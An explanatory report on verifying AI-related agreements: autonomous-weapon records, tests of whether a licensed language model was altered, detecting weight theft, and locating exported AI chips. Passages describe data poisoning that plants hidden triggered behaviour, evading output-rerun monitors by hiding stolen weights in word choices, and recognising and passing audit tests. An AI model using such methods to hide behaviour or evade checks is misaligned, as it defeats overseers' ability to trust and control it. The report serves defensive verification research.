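The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reached the opposite conclusion in its 2021 final report. The Cipher Brief's *a new warfighting paradigm* quotes its view that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". The commission also recommended that the United States develop ways to verify future agreements, since binding limits would probably require verification. The commission was not neutral on a ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, it ruled out US adherence to any binding prohibition on deploying autonomous weapons and argued that a treaty would deny the United States and its allies the benefits of these weapons.

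Altmann cites the commission's sentence and answers it with the 2013 scheme, but he and the commission disagree less than his title suggests. He accepts that nobody can confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon is unable to attack autonomously. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements that other experts can check, while no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens. But Altmann claims that inspectors can verify, with "an adequate degree of certainty", whether a person controlled each past attack.

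This would be enough for a war crimes inquiry, which examines past attacks. It does much less for military stability, which is one of Altmann's reasons for wanting a ban. He fears that two forces with autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis before people could intervene. A state could obey the rule for years while keeping an autonomous mode ready to switch on when a war began. Its records would be clean until then, and its rivals would know this and might prepare the same thing. Gubrud argued in 2014 that the ability to investigate suspicious attacks should be a sufficient deterrent. That seems optimistic if a government expects the war to be over before anyone requests the data.

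*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes secure hardware for AI chips, identifies the same limit. If the hardware in a military system only verified compliance, its owner could stop the verification and break the commitment at any time. The arrangement might still hold if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. Hardware that enforced a rule would give a stronger guarantee. In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, enforcement could mean that a weapon can't fire until its glass box has received a valid order from the console. An army would reasonably worry that a fault or jamming could disarm such a weapon.

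### The prospects for a treaty

States have rarely agreed to inspections as demanding as these. Wan and colleagues used the arms control database of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body with access rights checks what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level has no oversight, and it was the largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was the US–Russian nuclear treaty New START, which expired in February 2026.

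The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its counts are cruder than they look. One heading applies the 40 per cent figure to "all regulated weapons", but the figure refers to agreements, and one agreement may cover a single kind of bullet while another covers thousands of nuclear warheads. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and the dates are consistent with that explanation but don't test it.

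A treaty can work without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding "dumdum" bullets, although neither ban has compliance measures. But violations of those bans may be easier to detect, because doctors can recognise the injuries from a blinding laser, whereas the injuries from an autonomous attack look the same as those from a remotely controlled one.

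The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Expert meetings began in 2014, and in September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The next month, a committee chair proposed negotiations on a treaty, with a draft due by 2028.

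The convention's review conference did not agree to that when it ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Løvold (2026), writing as a campaigner for binding rules in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were gone from the text by 3:30 in the morning on the last night.

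Any single party could therefore keep verification out of whatever the group drafts. Wan and colleagues would prefer willing states to negotiate outside the convention, as they did over cluster munitions from 2007. That process produced a treaty with 111 signatories, not including the United States, Russia or China. If the same three states stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would put glass boxes on few of the weapons that matter most.

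Altmann has a more modest suggestion that needs no treaty. States could give their hashes to a trusted intermediary, which would confirm on request that a recording was authentic. A government accused of an autonomous attack could then publish the video with some hope that others would believe it, though nobody could oblige it to publish.

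## Tests of whether an AI model has been altered

A sealed engagement record can show that a person ordered an attack, but not whether the AI model that proposed the target was the approved one. Arms inspectors could tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by its neutron readings. A model's weights and code give off no comparable signal, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out, so an inspector must rely on records and tests of what the model does.

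Suppose a company licenses a language model to a foreign defence ministry for summarising maintenance reports, and the licence forbids further training. The company creates the first two records in the table, and the ministry's machines create the other two.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data log | Which files the company says it trained on | Whether the list is complete, and what the model learned from it |
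| Signed hash of the weights | That the ministry's file is identical to the one the company signed | Whether the model already had a flaw, and whether the ministry runs that file |
| Attestation | That a particular machine loaded the approved file | What other machines run, and whether someone has tampered with the chip |
| Log of inputs and outputs | Whether the approved model could have produced the logged replies | Requests that never reached the log |

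### The training-data log

A developer can hash every file it trains on and publish the hashes, but Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe that developers rarely tie such claims cryptographically to the model they describe. Hashes can identify the data and the weights, but they don't show that this data produced these weights. Someone would have to repeat at least part of the training to show that.

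Even a complete and accurate log may not show what the model learned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists, which contained no German. The trained model never answered in German. The researchers then repeated the training with the same 5,000 lists and 100,000 ordinary ones. The resulting model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt contained a particular name, and never when it didn't.

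The same effect occurred with harmful behaviour, but it was weaker. In one experiment, adding harmless examples raised the share of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent under one kind of instruction, but barely changed it under an ordinary one. In a simple image classifier, the share of marked test images that produced the planted error rose from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent. Clarke and colleagues think the contrast with harmless examples helps the model learn when the unwanted behaviour applies.

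An auditor who examined each data set separately could have approved both, even after training a trial model on the suspicious one. Auditors should therefore test the model trained on the full mixture. The finding comes from two language models, of four and eight billion parameters, and one tiny classifier, all trained on data the researchers constructed, so nobody yet knows how often the effect occurs by accident or in the largest models.

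Checking a sample of the training data is an even weaker test. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. If 250 poisoned documents were among 100 million, an auditor who read 100,000 at random would have about a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to recognise it as poisoned.

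### Signing the weights

The developer can sign the model when training ends. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A large model consists of many files, so the signing program hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is a separate file, which leaves the model unchanged. The ministry or an inspector can then check the files against the manifest.

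*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the model-signing software in April 2025. The software accepts models of any format and size, and developers can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore, a public signing service. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

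Signing a model works well against a swapped download. Google (2023) cited PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a security firm put a doctored model on a public sharing site. If models were signed, a doctored copy would either fail the signature check or be traceable to whoever signed it.

A signature proves only who made a claim about a model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves users to decide which signers to trust, and to lower that trust if a claim turns out to be false. A developer that had unknowingly trained a hidden behaviour into its model would still sign it, and the model would pass every later comparison with the signed hash.

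The coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, describes three levels of signing. The first is a basic signature, the second links a model to the models and other components it came from, and the third adds structured statements that software can check against a policy. The second level could help trace approved modifications to exported models, because a fine-tuned version would carry a chain of signatures back to the original, but a ministry that retrained the model in breach of its licence would have no reason to sign the result. In 2025 OpenSSF was still planning to add training-data sources and hardware details to its format.

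An operator could keep the signed model file on a disk for inspectors and run a different one. In a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs stored model files but not a model's outputs. Sharif also writes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

### Attestation of a running model

Remote attestation can help verify that the program in memory matches the file on disk. The machine loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware then signs a statement of what was loaded. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this to show that the model a government tested is the one that later went into service.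 They expected minimal versions soon, because NVIDIA already sells chips with the necessary features, but warned that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

The main weakness of attestation is that the ministry keeps the machine in its own building and can work on it for months. If it extracted the chip's private key, it could sign a false statement that looked exactly like a true one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes a different way to verify outputs, describes attestation as moving trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to leaks through side channels such as timing. The paper adds that attestation depends on particular NVIDIA-style confidential-computing chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. An importing state may worry that the vendor or its government could use the keys to fake evidence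 against it.

Tamper-resistant enclosures and regular visits would make the hardware harder to attack, but they would not help if the ministry ran an altered copy of the model on a server it had never declared.

Speed is another problem, because the protected environments on ordinary processors are slow at running large models. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a division of labour in which an unprotected AI chip does the heavy arithmetic and the protected processor checks it with Freivalds' algorithm. Most of that arithmetic is the multiplication of large tables of numbers, or matrices. If the chip reports that A × B = C, the processor picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

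A(Br) = Cr

For matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, computing A × B directly takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million. If r consists of random zeros and ones and the arithmetic is exact, a wrong answer passes the test at most half the time. Repeating the test twenty times, with a new random r each time, reduces that chance to less than one in a million.

### Comparing behaviour

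An outsider with no access to the hardware can still ask the model questions. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even the approved model will answer the same prompt differently each time. The outsider therefore has to compare a collection of answers from the model being tested with a collection from the approved model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical problem. They sent the same prompts many times to a reference copy and to the service under test. They then counted how many tokens (words or parts of words) two answers to the same prompt had in common, position by position. For example, suppose two answers from the reference copy share 12 tokens on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from each shares only 9. The distance between the two collections is

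12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6

If both collections came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To test whether 6 is too large, the program repeats the calculation 1,000 times with both collections drawn from the reference copy and counts how often chance alone produces a distance of 6 or more.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, with up to 50 tokens per answer. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the test detected a median of 77.4 per cent of models altered by watermarking or quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits). The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which alters a model's answers very little.

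The result for further training is more relevant to the ministry's licence. The researchers trained one of Meta's Llama models on 1,000 examples, and after a single pass the test detected the change more than half the time. It did so even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Retraining a model for one purpose therefore tends to cause detectable changes in its responses to unrelated prompts, though the test doesn't show what the training was for.

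Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one was about as far from the real Llama as a different company's model would be. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, had disclosed using quantization but passed every test. Either the tested services weren't quantized or the test didn't detect the quantization. A failure could also have several explanations, such as a software fault or a lawful cost saving.

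Later researchers found that honest services vary more than the 2024 test allowed for. Hosts use different temperature (randomness) settings, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated a version of Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test had no power to detect a host that secretly sent 10 per cent of requests to another model. A later test based on token rankings did no better.

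The company's own method relies on the fact that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, while answers from another model stand out one by one. It gives each answer a score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how improbable token t is under the claimed model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of sₜ under that model. The program finds the single temperature that brings the scores for the whole batch closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

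With 200 requests, the method detected 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. The method did worst when one deployment of the previous version of the same model answered a quarter of the requests. It detected this substitution 78 per cent of the time with short answers and fixed settings, but only 7 per cent of the time with longer answers and the host's default settings. A supplier checking whether a customer had moved to a slightly altered copy would also have to tell two nearly identical models apart.

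Other tests in 2026 did well when the differences between models were clearer. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows, chosen because the official model answers them consistently. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, across 16 commercial services, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that reduced numerical precision was detectable with some questions and models but not others.

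A dishonest operator might also recognise a test and behave well during it, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists as one way to defeat an outside auditor. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) responds by analysing each question separately before combining the results, so that strong evidence from a few questions still counts. An auditor would do better to use questions that resemble the ministry's normal work and to change them often.

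These tests can also be applied to diverted access, such as access bought from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the official providers refuse customers. They checked 24 model offerings from three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Some customers who think they have got around a restriction may therefore be using a weaker model, so an investigator who finds an account with a reseller shouldn't assume that it gave access to the restricted model.

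Zhang and colleagues stress that a pass in one period is not evidence about the next, because a reseller can change the model behind the service at any time. They also treat a match with another model's fingerprint as evidence of substitution, but not proof.

None of these comparisons is good at finding a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The German-speaking model in Clarke and colleagues' experiment would have looked normal to an auditor who never used the right name. If the behaviour was already there when the company approved the model, the reference copy has it too.

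### Rerunning logged outputs

A verifier who has the approved model's weights can also recompute particular replies. The ministry logs each prompt, each reply and the seed, a number that determines all the model's random choices. The verifier picks some entries, runs their prompts and seeds through the approved model on a trusted machine, and checks whether the replies match those in the log.

Machines running the same unaltered model don't always produce the same output. Computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 4 in turn, but it computes 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. The order in which AI chips add numbers depends on the hardware and on how many requests they are handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the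 same prompt 1,000 times, with its random choices turned off, and gave 80 different answers.

Karvonen and colleagues allow for this by measuring how large each disagreement is. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the program adds a random amount fixed by the seed to each score, then picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the ministry's log contains "pump", but on the verifier's machine "valve" totals 7.411 and "pump" 7.410. Rounding could easily explain that. If the totals are 9.2 and 6.1, something else is probably wrong.

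The verifier reads the logged reply and checks every position in parallel. It doesn't generate a new reply, because one difference unrelated to tampering would change everything after it. Checking in parallel is also several times faster than generating text.

In tests on three models, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished 4-bit quantization from the unaltered model almost perfectly after 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). Detecting reduced precision in the model's working memory, a subtler change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the researchers allowed for several types of chip, the method could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes in one of the models. A supplier that knows exactly which hardware its customer uses can therefore run a stricter test.

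A variant compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations and detects 4-bit quantization from only two tokens. The operator has to record these samples as the model runs. The samples show that the approved model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

An alarm can come from an ordinary fault as well as from tampering. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A rerun would flag such a fault as readily as an altered model.

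The larger obstacle is access to the model and its inputs. *FlashProve-Next* points out that a verifier needs the weights, the full text of the prompts and the seed, which an ordinary customer of a closed model never has. In the licensing example, the company has the weights, but the ministry would have to show it the maintenance reports. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning work in a data centre that both sides trust, but call that "a tall order".

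Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for such a place. The operator would produce a mathematical proof that it had run the model correctly, which anyone could check without seeing the weights. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model took to process the same text. It also proved the result for a simplified version of the model with rounded numbers, not the version that runs. A lighter scheme in *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) added 0.97 per cent to the operator's computing time and 0.12 per cent for the verifier, who did not need to rerun the model.

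### Detecting theft of weights

A thief who controls a server can send out a model's weights inside ordinary replies by hiding data in the choice between equally plausible words. The replies would read normally, but they would differ from what the model should have written, so rerunning the model on the same prompts can expose them.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for detecting theft of a model's weights. A gateway outside the server logs every input, output and seed, and an isolated machine reruns a random sample to verify the outputs. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the researchers calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity without being detected. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

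The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of 10⁻², or 1 per cent, for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to each token, a company that rechecked ten million tokens a day would get up to 100,000 false alarms a day at the higher rate and up to 1,000 at the lower.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 classifier with the simplest possible rule, an alarm at the first token it labelled dangerous. Within 250 responses, the rule had raised an alarm on almost every honest stream of traffic, and it missed the paper's simpler attack completely. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left the alarm rule to whoever deployed the system, so this is a test of one way to use their work.

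The 2026 method adds up weak evidence over many responses. It starts with a score of 1 and after each response multiplies the score by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ sets how strongly each response counts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious response multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. If honest responses are suspicious 10 per cent of the time, the average multiplier is 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If an attack makes half of the responses suspicious, the score grows by a factor of 2.24 every two responses and passes 200 after about 14.

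Ville's inequality guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5 per cent) chance of reaching 200 on honest traffic, however long the monitoring lasts. The actual system averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious. It allows another 0.5 per cent for errors in estimating q, for an overall limit of 1 per cent.

The researchers tried the test on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses in each setting. It raised no false alarms. In the stronger attack, the thief knows the seed and can make the changes look more like rounding errors, but has to leak data more slowly.

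| Model | Tokens that differ on an honest rerun | Simpler attack: median responses before alarm | Stronger attack: streams caught at the slowest, middle and fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0%, 45.9%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 5.6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The system caught every stream of the simpler attack. Against the stronger attack, it performed worst on the two models with the highest levels of honest disagreement, which makes a leak easier to hide. Even so, the fastest leak it missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried only about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that a small secret, such as a password, could still be leaked.

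Both systems assume that the thief can't alter the log, and the 2025 design explicitly excludes attackers with unrestricted physical access to the machines. They suit a company protecting its own servers, but a buyer that has the weights on a disk in its own building can copy them without sending any replies.

### What the two surveys judged ready

In a report dated November 2024 and released as a preprint in June 2025, Scher and Thiergart concluded that most verification methods needed years of research. They said governments could start physical inspections at once. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart argued that such access can often make up for missing technology.

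Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* after interviewing 18 experts. They described six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They called only whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready". They expected that a determined state could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers made substantial progress.

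In their surveys, Scher and Thiergart thought whistleblower programmes and interviews were likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues considered their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The more cautious view seems right for an altered model, because a few engineers can retrain an existing model, whereas a secret programme with thousands of chips needs a large staff. There may be nobody else to report those engineers.

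The experiments on rerunning outputs have since made progress on one technical problem, the small numerical differences between machines running the same unaltered model. They haven't produced the trusted data centre that rival states would need, or the tamper-proof enclosures that Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Baker and colleagues also limited their survey to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. This scope would cover the training of a leading model but not most later changes to it. The further training that Gao and colleagues could often detect took only 42 steps on 1,000 examples. An international system built to the survey's scale would probably not detect training this small by the ministry, so the company would need a contractual right to query the model and check the weights on site.

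## Tests of location checks on exported AI chips

Location verification checks that an exported device is where its owner says it is. An AI chip can sign a reply to prove which chip it is, but the signature doesn't show where the chip is. GPS is poorly suited to AI chips because satellite signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and an attacker can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains. Most proposals instead measure how long the chip's reply takes to arrive. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne judged this method less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

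### From travel time to distance

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the landmark measures the time between sending and receiving. Since no signal travels faster than light, this time limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here t is the round-trip time and v is the signal's speed, and we divide by two because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds came from at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. In a vacuum light covers 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the vacuum speed, so an inspector who doesn't know the route should use the larger figure.

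The 10-millisecond example comes from *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a blog post that used a real connection between Microsoft's two cloud regions in South Korea. The regions, around Seoul and Busan, are about 325 km apart, but indirect cable routes and network equipment slow the reply. A landmark in Seoul that got a reply after 10 milliseconds could place the chip only within 1,000 km, an area that includes all of North Korea and parts of China and Japan. Based on the post's figures, showing that the chip was still in South Korea would require a much faster reply.

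| Place to rule out | Distance from Seoul | Slowest acceptable reply at fibre speed | Slowest acceptable reply at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 38 km | 0.38 ms | 0.25 ms |
| China, across the Yellow Sea | 390 km | 3.9 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Japan | 500 km | 5.0 ms | 3.3 ms |

The chip also needs time to sign, which the post guesses is less than a millisecond. If signing took half a millisecond, no chip in Seoul could meet the limit for North Korea. The landmark could subtract the usual signing time, but then an operator who made the chip sign faster could move it 10 km farther from the landmark, undetected, for every tenth of a millisecond saved. For sites close to a restricted country, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adding other evidence about the chip's network.

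### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark's measurement puts the chip inside a circle, so the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Suppose two landmarks 600 km apart get replies after 4 and 3 milliseconds. If the signals travel at fibre speed, the chip is within 400 km of the first landmark and 300 km of the second. The circles overlap in a lens 100 km wide and about 355 km long, which a third landmark could shorten.

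An operator can easily delay a reply, which makes the circles larger and the chip's location less certain. Making a distant chip seem close is much harder. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal in fibre needs at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back. A smuggler could put an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to receive the landmark's number, but that computer can't sign it, so it would have to forward the number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply. The delay check can therefore expose this kind of forwarding, which defeats ordinary remote attestation.

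This protection depends on using the physical speed limit to convert delay into distance. An unsigned design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes a tighter distance limit. Landmarks would measure the delays between one another and fit a curve that gives a likely maximum distance for each delay, with about 95 per cent of the measured distances below it. Such a curve might put a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds within 400 km. But an operator with a straight private cable could keep the chip 900 km away and reply in 9 milliseconds, making the chip appear to be within 400 km.

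*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns of this kind of attack through "dark fibre", spare cable that a company can lease and run itself. The design document argues that the attack takes considerable resources and that tracing the network route may expose it. These obstacles would probably deter a small reseller, but not a government that wanted thousands of chips. A regulator would be safer using the curve to decide which sites to inspect and the speed of light to decide which chips have passed.

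Congestion can cause false alarms. Because it only adds delay, each landmark in the design document sends about 20 pings and keeps the fastest reply. The system would flag a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days. The blog post suggests subtracting the time of an ordinary, unsigned ping to the chip's reported address, so that congestion on the shared route cancels out. The post acknowledges that an operator could hide the difference by slowing down the ordinary pings too.

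### The measurements so far

Supporters of location checks often cite a prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says it used Google Cloud Run servers, which suggests that rented cloud servers could serve as landmarks. Neither account names the team or gives a distance or an error. The prototype is therefore evidence that an H100 can take part in the exchange, but not of how precisely anyone can locate the chip.

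Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured the locations of other Nvidia chips and published the measurement errors in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented machines from cloud providers and timed network connections between the machines and landmarks around the world. For the B200 and the V100, the landmarks were devices in RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network. Alpay and Alpay calculated all distances by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre.

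| Machine | Landmarks used | Radius of the smallest circle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rented machine whose claimed site was Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Ruled out nine distant cities, but not Reykjavik |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; ruled out all 11 decoy sites |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; ruled out all 11 decoy sites |

The B200 and V100 tests used almost the same number of landmarks, but the B200 had one nearby, which got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds. Calculated with the speed of light in a vacuum, its circle would grow to about 119 km, still small enough for most countries. Another landmark in the B200 test reported a reply that was physically impossible for its registered position, probably because that position was recorded incorrectly, and the researchers discarded it. A regulator would have to verify where its landmarks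 are and keep smugglers from taking control of them, since a landmark under hostile control can report false response times.

For export control, however, the timed reply needs to come from the AI chip, and in these tests it did not have to. The B200's host ignored ordinary pings, so the probes connected to an open network port instead, which the host could answer without using the chip. A small computer at the approved site could have answered just as quickly while the B200 ran in another country. Alpay and Alpay argue that their separate test of the chip's identity solves this problem, but they did not make the chip's identity part of the timed reply. The hosts were also not known to be cheating, so the results measure accuracy and provide little evidence of resistance to attack.

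Earlier research on locating ordinary computers gives some reason to expect similar accuracy elsewhere. The design document cites errors below 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and comparable results in the United States with 450. According to the document, the method will probably work less well where domestic internet traffic leaves the country and comes back, as it does in some places with poorer networks.

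### Stolen keys

If a smuggler copies a chip's private key, the signed reply no longer shows where the chip is. A decoy computer in Kuala Lumpur can use the copied key to sign the landmark's number at once, while the real chip runs in Shenzhen. AI Frontiers quotes James Petrie, a chip security specialist, as saying that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and hard to remove. But a smuggler has the chip and plenty of time, and CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, warned that the H100's protections cannot withstand an attacker with physical access.

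*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising a chip by its physical quirks, which are harder to copy than a key. A program makes the chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences make the order in which the units reach the counter vary slightly from chip to chip. The landmark sends a random seed that changes the race, so an old answer can't be reused. Someone has to record each chip's answers to many seeds before it is sold, which would make the method awkward to use on chips already abroad.

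The researchers ran the program 480 times on 24 Nvidia H200 chips and used eight of every ten runs as the reference. A single new run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. They have not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive ageing, transport or temperature changes.

Time is a bigger problem than accuracy. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of 1 per cent would create 29 milliseconds of uncertainty. Light in fibre can travel 2,900 km and back in that time, which is farther than from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. To locate a chip within 100 km, the verifier would have to know the run time to within a millisecond, and a smuggler could shorten the run by far more than that by overclocking the chip. Tee and Happel's requirements for a secure version include solving both problems. Running the fingerprint separately from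 the ping wouldn't help, because a decoy with the stolen key could answer the ping while the distant chip produced the fingerprint.

Rigorous adversarial tests of these systems are only now being planned. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a programme in which a government-funded institute will try to fake attestations and tamper with the hardware. One goal is to detect when chips are moved without authorisation. The company builds and repairs the system but won't see the test plan in advance, and it promises to publish failures as well as successes.

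### What a silent chip proves

Keeping a chip offline is far easier than stealing its key. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga argues that knowing which chips are offline still helps the regulator. An offline chip doesn't reveal that it is in China, but it stops providing evidence that it is elsewhere, so officials can focus on the offline chips and worry less about the rest.

Silence by itself proves only that the landmark has received no valid reply. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can't respond while it is in a warehouse or on a ship. A firewall may be blocking the pings, or the data centre may have no internet connection. The chip may also have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year.

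A missed location check is stronger evidence of smuggling when chips that have not been smuggled rarely miss one. Suppose an exporter expects weekly replies from 10,000 chips, and smugglers have taken 100 of them and keep them offline. If 2 per cent of the other 9,900 miss a given week, 298 chips will be silent, about a third of them smuggled. If only 20 of those 9,900 are still silent after a month, five in six of the silent chips are smuggled. These invented figures illustrate why a regulator should first investigate chips that have been silent for a long time, especially when a single buyer's chips never come online.

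Location checks work only if the exporter knows which chips to expect and who has them. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, so Avellar and Grunewald want BIS, the US export-control bureau, to keep a central register of serial numbers and owners. BIS could then ask an owner to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would work for an offline chip, though embassy staff would have to recognise a replica or a switched label.

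Even a good reply gives only the chip's position at one moment, and the owner could put the chip on an aircraft the next day. Like any attestation, it also doesn't show who is using the chip. In an example from Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a chip in Singapore would pass every location check whether it ran cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

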